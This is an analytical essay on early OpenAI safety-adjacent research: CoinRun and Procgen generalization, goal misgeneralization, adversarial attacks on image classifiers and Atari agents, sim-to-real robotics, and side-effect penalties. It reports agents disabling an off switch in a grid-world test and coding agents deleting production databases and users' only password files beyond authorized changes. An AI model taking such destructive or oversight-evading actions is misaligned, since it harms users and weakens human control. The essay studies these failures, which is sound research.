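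Most of these techniques were routine in image recognition but rare in RL. Cobbe and colleagues thought this was because RL researchers usually tested agents on the environments they had trained on, where there is no generalization gap to reduce. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's CoinRun announcement, compared this to testing an image classifier on its training set.

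How many levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a second test, an agent had to find its way through random mazes while seeing only the squares near it. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones. The gap fell below one percentage point only with 64,000 mazes.

### Sixteen games in Procgen

A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 16 games, including CoinRun. In three of the others, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, a fish eats smaller fish to grow, and a starship flies through caves. All 16 games use small screen images of the same size and the same 15 actions, so researchers can train the same kind of agent on any of them.

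To measure generalization, Cobbe and colleagues recommended training on 500 levels of a game for 200 million steps, then testing on the full range of levels. Each run took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. For researchers with less computing power, they offered an easy setting with 200 levels and 25 million steps. To measure learning speed separately, they used unlimited levels for both training and testing.

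Because the games score differently, the researchers converted an agent's average reward *R* to a common scale:

*R<sub>norm</sub>* = (*R* − *R<sub>min</sub>*) / (*R<sub>max</sub>* − *R<sub>min</sub>*)

*R<sub>max</sub>* is roughly the best possible reward, and *R<sub>min</sub>* is what an agent earns if it trains without seeing the screen. In CoinRun these are 10 and 5, so an agent that averages 8 gets (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6.

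OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) reports a larger experiment, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game. Every game required 500 to 1,000 training levels before agents could generalize to new levels at all, and some required as many as 10,000 to close the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. Past a certain size, larger training sets also improved performance on the training levels themselves, whereas in image recognition training performance usually falls as the training set grows. The paper's explanation is that a varied set works as an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

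Network size mattered here too. Making the IMPALA network two or four times as wide improved learning speed and generalization, while the small network from the CoinRun experiments almost completely failed to learn.

Another experiment imitated Atari games, where the player meets the same levels in the same order. Agents learned to get through the first several levels of most games and seemed to be making progress, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general. A score earned on a fixed sequence of levels is therefore poor evidence of skill. A 2020 competition described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) went further and evaluated entries on four additional games that the organizers had held back.

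### Reasons to count it as safety work

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed training on many distributions as one approach to distributional shift, and also called for ways to stress-test a model on data sufficiently different from anything in its training. CoinRun and Procgen bear on the first idea by measuring how much variety an agent needs in training before its skill carries over even to very similar levels. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) discusses broadening the training data as a way to narrow the difference between training and deployment.

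Some of the same people also worked on both safety and generalization. Schulman co-wrote the 2016 agenda and the Sonic, CoinRun and Procgen papers. In the Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues, including Amodei, shared the concern behind CoinRun that older benchmarks require little generalization. Citing the 2016 agenda, they called this "of special interest for safety" because of distributional shift, and they randomized Safety Gym's layouts in response. OpenAI thanked Ray and Achiam for their comments on the Procgen paper.

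Anyone who accepts Amodei's view that good safety research looks like ordinary machine learning can't dismiss CoinRun just because its announcement doesn't mention safety.

### Reasons not to

The researchers' own descriptions are still some evidence against calling this safety work. Neither the CoinRun paper nor the Procgen paper cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The omission would mean little for most researchers, but Schulman had helped write the agenda and would have known that it included distributional shift. Both papers are about overfitting and better benchmarks. OpenAI described Procgen as its RL team's standard platform and hoped to use it to design "more capable and efficient agents". In a 2018 profile, Innovators Under 35's *John Schulman*, Schulman praised Sonic as a test of how well algorithms transfer learned skills to new situations.

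Staffing supports the same conclusion. Amodei, Christiano and Irving did not write any of the three papers, and OpenAI's announcements don't credit them either. The closest link to the safety team is Tom Brown, who co-authored the 2017 work on human comparisons and contributed to early versions of Gym Retro.

A more basic objection is that the distribution doesn't shift in CoinRun, because the same program generates the training and test levels. In the notation of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", *p\** equals *p<sub>0</sub>*. The gap between training and test performance exists because the agent has seen a limited sample of levels, and it disappears as the sample grows, as the table shows.

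The distinction between poor generalization and distributional shift is more than a matter of labels, because the two problems need different remedies. Although 100 training levels can count as one distribution and all the generator's levels as another, an agent that does badly on unseen CoinRun levels needs to train on more levels from the same generator. Amodei's speech recognizer, by contrast, would still struggle with a British accent after another 10,000 hours of American speech.

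The Sonic contest came closer to a real shift because different designers made its final levels. However, each agent could practise on each new level for a million steps with the reward visible, whereas Amodei and colleagues were concerned with systems that get little or no labelled data once they are in use. CoinRun was stricter in that it allowed no extra practice, but its test levels did not come from different designers. So neither benchmark tested how an agent behaves in a changed environment when it gets no further reward to learn from.

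The researchers also did not test whether an agent can tell that it is failing, which was the other half of the 2016 definition of robustness. They reported only how well the agents played. PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict how much more reward the agent will collect, so they could have checked whether the critic's predictions dropped when the agent was about to die.

On balance, CoinRun and Procgen were capability research on a subject close to the agenda. They helped researchers tell memorization from skill, which anyone studying accidents needs to be able to do. But OpenAI did not present the work as safety research, and its safety staff did not do it. The benchmarks also measured only how well agents performed on new levels of a familiar kind, which is the easiest part of the problem that "Concrete Problems" described in 2016.

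### Moving the coin

CoinRun did become a standard safety example, through researchers who met through AI Safety Camp and were mostly at European universities. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

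Moving the coin is a true distributional shift. In the original game the coin is always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level. An agent can't learn which of the two its designers meant from more levels made by the same generator. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, trained an agent on 100,000 levels, far more than the larger network had needed to close the generalization gap in 2018. The agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the study suggests that the small difference may come only from better skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

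Going right is probably also easier to learn than recognizing a coin. In Procgen, an agent trained without seeing the screen still earned 5 of CoinRun's 10 points on average, meaning it reached the coin in about half the levels.

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. Their conference slides give the example of a CoinRun agent that sees the screen with the wrong contrast. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad results.

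It also differs from reward hacking. The boat-racing agent got a high score from a reward its designers had chosen badly, whereas CoinRun's reward is correct and the agent that runs past the coin earns nothing.

Langosco and colleagues define the failure formally by comparing two explanations of a path *τ* that an agent takes. The first, that the agent is pursuing some goal, gives the path probability *p<sub>agt</sub>*(*τ*), and the second, that it is following a fixed rule with no goal, gives *p<sub>dev</sub>*(*τ*). Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low but *p<sub>agt</sub>*(*τ*) is on average larger than *p<sub>dev</sub>*(*τ*). They tested the definition on a small grid. When the agent walked to the place where the goal used to be, the calculated probability that it was pursuing a goal was 99.99%. The probability was 6.7% for an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck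 when it started elsewhere. The definition is hard to use outside simple problems like this one because it requires a list of possible goals and a great deal of computation.

A further experiment tested what the CoinRun agent had learned to pursue. The coin usually lies next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. However, the critic predicted the most reward when the agent was next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An agent that had just run past the coin would therefore reach the wall while the critic was predicting the most reward. Amodei and colleagues had warned about this kind of silent, confident failure in 2016, and the researchers found it as soon as they changed the test distribution and examined the predictions.

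The results also offer some support for training on varied levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But in both cases the researchers knew which feature to vary. Procgen's designers had varied the platforms, crates and obstacles but kept the coin at the end of every level.

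A little variety in training is not always enough. In the maze game, agents trained with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another version, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. Their training had not shown that this was wrong, because colour and shape had always gone together.

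*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that inputs can look familiar even though their relation to the right answer has changed. A CoinRun level with a moved coin still has the same coin, platforms and monsters, so a check for strange images might not flag it. The 2023 study tried a different remedy. Its agent kept learning in the changed levels without any reward there, and the study reports that it learned to go for the coin. This is close to the setup Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, with plenty of labelled data in training and almost none in use.

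## Adversarial examples and simulation-to-robot transfer

In CoinRun and Procgen, the same generator produced the training and test levels. But OpenAI's research on adversarial examples and on moving robot controllers from simulation into the real world exposed networks to inputs unlike their training data.

### Small chosen changes and wholesale ones

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares adversarial examples to optical illusions. A network recognizes a photograph of a panda, but classifies it as a gibbon after someone adds a faint pattern. Such images can still fool a network after being printed and photographed with a phone.

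A change this small has an effect because the attacker chooses which way to shift each pixel. Suppose a network adds up 28,224 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If every pixel shifts by 0.001 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 28. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, typically changing the total by less than 0.2. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave linearly over surprisingly large ranges, as Huang, Papernot and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017).

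Amodei told Wiblin that adversarial examples were related to distributional shift but separate from it. An adversarial example involves a small, carefully chosen change to an input, while distributional shift is a "holistic" change. His example of distributional shift was the photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. It was trained mostly on pictures of white people and gave no warning that the photos differed from its training data. He described the two kinds of change as orthogonal directions, so a network that resists one may still fail at the other.

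In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," Amodei and colleagues discussed adversarial examples under reward hacking, because an agent might find inputs that fool a learned reward. They discussed deliberate attackers separately, under security.

### Attacks on game-playing agents

Ian Goodfellow, a research scientist at OpenAI, led its early work on adversarial examples. He and Nicolas Papernot of Penn State created cleverhans, an open-source library for measuring how vulnerable a model is to them.

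Huang and colleagues, including Goodfellow, tested whether adversarial examples also work on RL agents. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms, kept the best ones, and altered the images those agents saw while playing. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the agent's score by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable agents, and those trained with DQN, a form of Q-learning, were the most vulnerable.

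An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 disappears when someone saves the picture. An attacker would have to alter the numbers on their way into the network, which is difficult. Larger changes to a few pixels lowered scores even more, and one of them added a false ball in Pong. Attackers also didn't need access to the agent itself, because changes designed against a separately trained agent still lowered scores significantly in most games, though by less.

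OpenAI reported that only two kinds of defence had helped much, including adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data. An attacker with more computing power could easily break both. According to OpenAI, this was because a defence has to produce good outputs for every possible input, while networks normally receive only a tiny fraction of them.

### A contest about confident mistakes

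*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, September 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that every human judge agreed clearly showed a bird or clearly showed a bicycle. Previous research had mostly limited attackers to small changes. The defending model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". One confident wrong answer would defeat it, and the first model to go 90 days without one would win half the prize money.

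A model that always abstained would never be wrong, so each entry also had to classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. It could abstain on all of an attacker's pictures.

This comes close to the second half of the 2016 definition of robustness, that a system should recognize when it is performing badly. Brown and colleagues wanted protection from accidents as well as attackers. Their example was a home assistant that mishears a name and sends a private message to the wrong person. An assistant that recognized it was unsure of the name could ask first.

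OpenAI's part in the contest was small. Only one of the six authors, Christiano, worked there. The other five, including Goodfellow, were at Google Brain by then.

The organizers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. According to the project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a standard network correctly classified 100% of the ordinary pictures but only 1.6% of those from one attack and 4% from another. The network could abstain on a fifth of the pictures, so it was confidently wrong about nearly all the remaining attack pictures. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on every test in the warm-up. As of November 2025, the page still stated that the organizers were checking the entry and preparing the full contest.

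### Defences against attacks nobody expected

OpenAI's last paper on adversarial examples in this period came closer to distributional shift. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) compared an unforeseen attack to a mismatch between training and test data, since a model prepared for one kind of distortion may encounter another. They therefore trained models against one attack and tested them on others, including artificial fog and snow.

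Their score, UAR, compares a model's accuracy under an attack with that of specialist models trained against that attack. It is the sum of the model's accuracies at six strengths of the attack, divided by the specialist models' total and multiplied by 100. If the model's accuracies add up to 210 percentage points and the specialist models' to 420, the model's UAR is 50.

The table, from a later revision of the paper, shows models trained against the most common attack, which changes each pixel by up to a fixed amount on a scale of 0 to 255. The last column averages each model's scores on six other attacks.

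| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on ordinary images | UAR, same attack | Average UAR, six other attacks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against the known attack also helped against the others up to a point, beyond which it made the model worse at everything else. Someone who tested only the known attack would have picked the model in the fifth row, which did worse on the other attacks than the one trained with changes of 4. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) warns that testing on a single distortion can give "a false sense of security". Training against a different standard attack raised the average to 50.7. Training against both at once took twice the computation and raised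 it only to 50.9.

The fog and snow complicate Amodei's distinction. Bad weather changes a whole image, as distributional shift does, but Kang and colleagues also let the attacker choose where the fog lay and how bright the snowflakes were. Random fog and snow barely affected the networks, but light snow controlled by an attacker fooled them more effectively than heavy random snow. So a network can cope with typical bad weather and still fail confidently on images that a random sample would rarely include.

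### How far the adversarial work followed the agenda

OpenAI presented this work as safety research. Its 2017 post called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety", a phrase close to the title of Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper. But Goodfellow described his subject in *Breaking things is easy* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2016) as the security and privacy of machine learning, which Amodei and colleagues had deliberately left out of their paper.

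Neither Amodei nor Christiano, who made up the safety team in 2017, wrote the attack paper or the post. By 2019, work on adversarial examples was more closely linked to the 2016 agenda and the safety team. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the agenda's six authors, worked on the paper about unforeseen attacks while at OpenAI and Berkeley. Tom Brown, who had returned from Google, also worked on it. The safety team's new Robustness group included adversarial examples among its research questions.

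Huang and colleagues measured game scores and Kang and colleagues measured accuracy, but neither group tested whether a network's confidence fell when it was wrong. Only the bird-and-bicycle contest, which Google ran, tested that. The 2019 paper is therefore good evidence that OpenAI worked on part of the distributional shift problem, while the 2017 work was mainly security research that OpenAI had good reason to care about.

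### Training in many inaccurate simulations

OpenAI's robotics researchers trained RL agents in simulators because the agents needed far more practice than a physical robot could supply. Simulators model friction, lighting and much else slightly inaccurately, so the agents faced distributional shift on a real robot. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and the real world the reality gap.

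Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, varied the simulator so much that the real world might look like one more variation, rather than trying to make the simulator more accurate. They trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For every training image, they randomly changed the textures, the lights, the camera's position and the other objects on the table. Many scenes looked nothing like a real room, with checkerboard patterns or colour gradients on every surface.

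The researchers then tested the network on 480 real webcam images of eight geometric objects, without any further training. Its average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. Some individual errors were much larger. For a partly hidden tetrahedron, the average was 3.2 cm, with a standard deviation of 5.8 cm. When the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, they found that almost every kind of variation mattered, except random noise in the image.

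### The robot hand

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to a human-like robot hand with five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to a target orientation. After each success it got a new target, until it dropped the block.

If *d<sub>t</sub>* is the angle between the block and its target at step *t*, the reward was

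*r<sub>t</sub>* = *d<sub>t</sub>* − *d<sub>t+1</sub>*

with 5 added for reaching a target and 20 subtracted for a drop. The first part is potential-based, like the suggested fix for the boat race, so the hand could not profit from turning the block back and forth.

At the start of each simulated episode, the software picked new physical properties. The block's mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal value, and friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times. Gravity also varied a little. The researchers added delays and small random pushes to stand in for effects they couldn't model. The network had a memory, so it could learn how heavy the block was from the first few movements and adjust its grip. Training used 384 machines, which produced about two years of simulated experience every hour.

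The researchers also withheld the readings from the hand's fingertip touch sensors from the network. Those readings depend on air pressure and temperature, which are hard to simulate, and leaving them out kept differences between simulated and real readings from misleading the network.

The resulting controller worked on the physical hand, although it had trained only in simulation. It learned several grasps that people use, without human demonstrations. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) extended the project from blocks to an object much harder to manipulate, again with heavy randomization.

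### Distributional shift or a way to make robots work?

The roboticists described their method in terms that fit the 2016 paper well. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) defines domain randomization as randomizing non-essential aspects of the training distribution to generalize better to a test distribution that is hard to model. In the 2016 paper's notation, this widens *p<sub>0</sub>* in the hope that it will include *p\**. For example, the hand's training covers conditions similar to real friction at 1.2 times the simulator's normal value, but not at 1.5 times.

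Moving from simulation to reality is a real distributional shift, unlike CoinRun's new levels. Amodei called it the long-term version of the problem, and asked Wiblin to imagine a very capable system, trained in simulation, that might accidentally break things in the real world. Training in simulation also helps with safe exploration because, as Tobin and colleagues noted, random exploration can be dangerous on physical hardware.

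The researchers knew which robot hand their system would control. They measured the real hand, centred many of the random ranges on those measurements, and imitated faults they had seen, such as a tracking system that briefly loses a marker. But the problem of distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also includes changes that nobody prepared for. The robots had no way to report such a change. The vision network gave the controller a position and an orientation, but no estimate of how reliable they were.

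By the other two tests, this robotics work was capability research. Tobin and colleagues wanted faster and cheaper data for robotics, and Irving's 2019 slides list robotics under capabilities, as a "hero task" that OpenAI would learn from along the way. Alex Ray worked on both the object detector and the hand and later co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, but one shared researcher is not enough to classify the robots as a safety project.

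"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described collecting a representative range of training conditions as "an engineering approach" to distributional shift. OpenAI's roboticists carried out that approach very well, though for their own reasons.

### After 2019

*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) traces a line of research from OpenAI's two robot-hand projects to later systems from other groups, such as DeXtreme and Visual Dexterity. Language models can now choose what to randomize. In one such system, DrEureka, the model's ranges worked as well as ranges that people had designed.

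Adversarial robustness remained a recognized safety topic at OpenAI. While still there, Schulman helped write a new research roadmap with Carlini, Steinhardt and others (2021). It lists four problems, the first two being robustness (withstanding hazards) and monitoring (identifying them). These roughly match the two halves of the 2016 definition, so Schulman and Steinhardt, who had both worked on the original agenda, now treated them as separate problems.

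None of the work on adversarial examples or robots included the experiment on calibrated speech recognition that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed in 2016, though there may have been an unpublished or later attempt. The contest came closest, but a model could win it by abstaining on every difficult picture, which is a simpler skill than calibration.

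## Side effects: the problem that got no OpenAI project

Between 2016 and 2019, OpenAI worked on at least part of every other accident problem, but it doesn't seem to have published a project devoted to side effects. Searches of arXiv, where most machine learning papers appear, found none. Those searches don't cover OpenAI's own list of publications, so a blog post or small code release could exist.

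OpenAI probably had no larger project on side effects, since its safety researchers didn't mention one in 2019 when they had reason to. In his April 2019 slides, Irving described four safety groups: Reflection, Robustness, Clarity (which studied what neural networks are "thinking") and Foresight (which studied how networks change as they grow). He listed no questions about side effects under any of them. When Ray and colleagues reviewed research on side effects for the Safety Gym paper later that year, they cited work from DeepMind and Berkeley but none from OpenAI.

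### The penalties proposed in 2016

Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. This is the argument for a general penalty on changing the environment, though such a penalty still requires a definition of "change".

A penalty on the room's distance from its starting state gives the robot a reason to spare the vase, but also a reason to undo changes that people make. If the owner carries the vase to the kitchen to fill it with water, the penalty goes up, and the robot can lower it by taking the vase back. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) reports a worse case in a simulated room with a toy train running along a track. An agent with this kind of penalty immediately broke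 the train, which kept it in one place.

Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing avoids this problem but creates another. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) put a vase on a conveyor belt and rewarded an agent for lifting it off before it reached the end and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a change. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back.

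Amodei and colleagues also suggested learning the penalty. A system would train on many tasks, with separate parameters for the task and for side effects, and would keep only the side-effect parameters when it moved to a new task.

Another idea was to limit the agent's influence, so that a cleaning robot wouldn't bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. Empowerment, an existing measure of influence, is roughly the amount of information an agent's choice of actions can carry about the future. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that it measures precision of control better than impact. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as one bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. An agent penalized for empowerment might also destroy the vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

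### Counting lost options

Krakovna and colleagues worked at DeepMind, and their penalty measures how many possible situations an agent has put out of reach. It is called relative reachability:

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*x*</sub> max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all *N* states *x* of the environment. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't.

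In a simple example, a room has three places for a robot to stand and two vases, each either whole or broken, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. While both vases are whole, the robot can still reach all 12. If it breaks one, it can reach only the six states in which that vase is broken, so the penalty is 6/12 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only three, and the penalty is 9/12 = 0.75. An older measure, based only on how hard it was to return to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to avoid breaking the other.

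The agent maximizes its task reward minus *β* times the penalty, where *β* sets how much side effects matter. Suppose *β* is 10, and a robot loses 2 points in time by walking around a vase but 5 points by breaking it. The robot walks around it. If the task is to make an omelette and success earns 50 points, the robot still breaks the eggs, because side effects can subtract at most 10 points. A strict rule against irreversible actions would prevent the robot from making the omelette.

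The penalty gets weaker as damage adds up. With ten vases in the room, breaking the last one adds only about 0.001 to *d*. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

The later version of their paper takes its baseline from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). The penalty compares the agent's action at each step with doing nothing at that step alone. The agent is then penalized once for taking the vase off the belt and gains nothing by putting it back. This can still go wrong when doing nothing is dangerous. If a car on a winding road would crash without steering, an agent driving it is not penalized for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

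In one test, an agent had to move a box to reach its goal. Agents with no penalty, or with the older measure, pushed the box into a corner and couldn't get it back out. Agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer path and left the box where they could move it again. But the researchers tried eight values of *β* for each environment and kept the one that did best on a hidden score measuring what the designer wanted. Someone with a new task wouldn't have that score, so although the experiments show that a good setting exists, they don't show that a designer could find it. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is practical only in small grid worlds.

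### Random goals, tidy rooms and the Game of Life

Turner and colleagues, at Oregon State University and Berkeley, considered which goals an agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that keeps many goals achievable should avoid spilling it. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent randomly generated goals and penalizes any action that changes how well it could achieve them. Five random goals were enough for the method to work in their grid worlds, although none of the goals was about side effects.

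They penalized gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes more able to achieve almost anything. In their test, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to avoid disabling the switch. A version that compared only single steps disabled it, since delaying a shutdown by one step looks like a small change.

Both penalties also discourage side effects that people would welcome. Shah and colleagues, mostly at Berkeley, tried instead to work out which changes people would mind. If someone has been living in a room full of unbroken vases, that person has probably been taking care not to break them. Their algorithm infers the person's preferences from the state of the room and what the person might have done before the robot arrived. In one test, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running. The agent inferred that the person wanted the train to run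 and replaced the battery. Agents with the relative reachability penalty let the train stop, because the penalty counted replacing the battery as a side effect.

The method misses anything the person never had to avoid. When the vase stood far from the person's usual path, the robot walked through it. The researchers also gave the algorithm a list of relevant features and an exact model of how the room worked, which a household robot wouldn't have.

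In December 2019, Wainwright and Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a San Francisco nonprofit, introduced a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0*. SafeLife takes place on a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points for building some patterns and removing others. It earns nothing for the fragile green patterns, and the test measures side effects by how far these end up from where they would have been without the agent. Agents trained with the standard algorithm PPO did their tasks well but wrecked much of the rest of the grid.

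This is close to the vase experiment proposed in 2016. Six months after SafeLife's release, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, using a single random goal. The method led to about 28% to 75% as many side effects as plain PPO, and it matched or beat PPO's reward on three of the tasks. They also tested the simple penalty on distance from the starting state, which limited side effects well on the three tasks with static patterns. On the fourth, where new cells kept appearing by themselves, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

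### Penalized vases and Inverse Reward Design

OpenAI's Safety Gym includes vases, and its cost function penalizes a robot for touching or moving one. But someone had to specify that penalty, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had asked how an agent could avoid damage that nobody had listed. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that it would be cheating to train a SafeLife agent with a specific penalty for disturbing the green cells. By that standard, Safety Gym doesn't test side effects, though Ray and colleagues didn't say that it did. They listed general impact penalties among the methods meant to avoid hand-written safety rules, and argued that constraints could complement such methods.

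*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which had a partial link to OpenAI, came closer. It named negative side effects and reward hacking as the two failures to prevent. In its example, an engineer named Alice trains a robot on maps of grass and dirt, rewarding it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. Later the robot meets lava, which Alice never thought about, and if it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight in.

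They proposed that the robot should treat Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants. Let *w* be the reward she wrote and *w\** the one she really has in mind. The robot assumes that

*P*(*w* | *w\**) ∝ exp(*β* × expected true reward in training)

where the expectation is over the behaviour that *w* produces on the training maps, and *β* here stands for how good Alice is at designing rewards. Since those maps have no lava, a true reward of 0 for lava and one of −10 fit her choice equally well. Suppose a shortcut through one lava square saves 3 points. The robot gains 3 if lava is harmless and loses 7 if it isn't. It plans for the worse case and goes around.

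The agent avoided lava much more often than one that took the reward literally, even when it saw only raw sensor readings and had no label for lava. It did less well when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that sometimes mistook lava for the target. The researchers acknowledged that such a robot would also avoid a pot of gold it hadn't seen before. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out a more basic limit, that the method assumes the reward is right for the training environment. If Alice's training maps had included a vase and she had forgotten to mention it, the robot would have inferred that she didn't care about it.

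"Inverse Reward Design" was Berkeley research with an OpenAI connection. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley announced the paper under the headline "CHAI and OpenAI Work Together on Inverse Reward Design" and said that one of the authors was from OpenAI (CHAI, 2017). This was Pieter Abbeel, who was also at Berkeley and gave OpenAI as an affiliation in a footnote. All five authors had Berkeley addresses, nobody from OpenAI's safety team took part, and OpenAI isn't among the funders they thanked.

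### Possible reasons for the gap

Nobody who worked at OpenAI appears to have explained why it had no side-effects project, so the reasons here are inferences.

The most plausible explanation is that the safety team expected human feedback to reduce side effects. Amodei and colleagues had noted in 2016 that better oversight could do this. If people can see the broken vase, they will prefer the clip without it, and a reward model trained on their choices should learn to penalize breakage. A method that might help with several problems also suited a safety team of two. Krakovna and colleagues doubted that human feedback would be enough. They thought it unclear whether an agent could learn a general rule about side effects from human oversight, and expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable, though they noted that the two approaches could be combined.

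The technical limits of the penalties explain less. The penalties worked only in small grid worlds until 2020, but nobody had trained an Atari agent from human comparisons in 2016 either, and OpenAI pursued that anyway. OpenAI may also have seen no need to duplicate other groups' research, but this can explain its choices only after June 2018, when relative reachability appeared, two years after the agenda.

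The available environments may also have discouraged work on side effects, since an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot on an empty floor has little to break. Amodei and colleagues wrote that side effects were much more likely in complex environments and that this might explain why so few people had studied them.

### Side effects of software agents

Research on general penalties continued at DeepMind. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) rewarded agents for staying able to do tasks that someone might give them later. But the problem became urgent only when language models began to work in people's files, inboxes and databases, where they could do a lot of damage.

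In 2025 a coding agent from Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026 an agent running in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS, along with a backup on the same volume. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases and tests four coding products on 500 harmless requests. One request was to tidy up a folder that held junk, project files and the only copy of a set of passwords. Three of the four products deleted the passwords.

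Collections of such accidents give an idea of the damage, but not of how often it happens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 reports of harm to files, 42% of which included harm outside the project the agent was working on. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rates 326 of 547 failures by coding agents as high or critical in severity.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) is more useful for estimating how often side effects occur. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized, and any other change counts as collateral damage. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The overall rate was highest for Qwen 3.5 Plus (25.9%) and lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (5.5%). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a rate of 7.5%.

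Those totals include deliberately ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two emails fit the description. In these cases the agent was supposed to ask for clarification, and any action counted as damage. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs had side effects. That figure is a fairer measure of the problem described in 2016, and it is still high for an assistant that handles dozens of requests a day.

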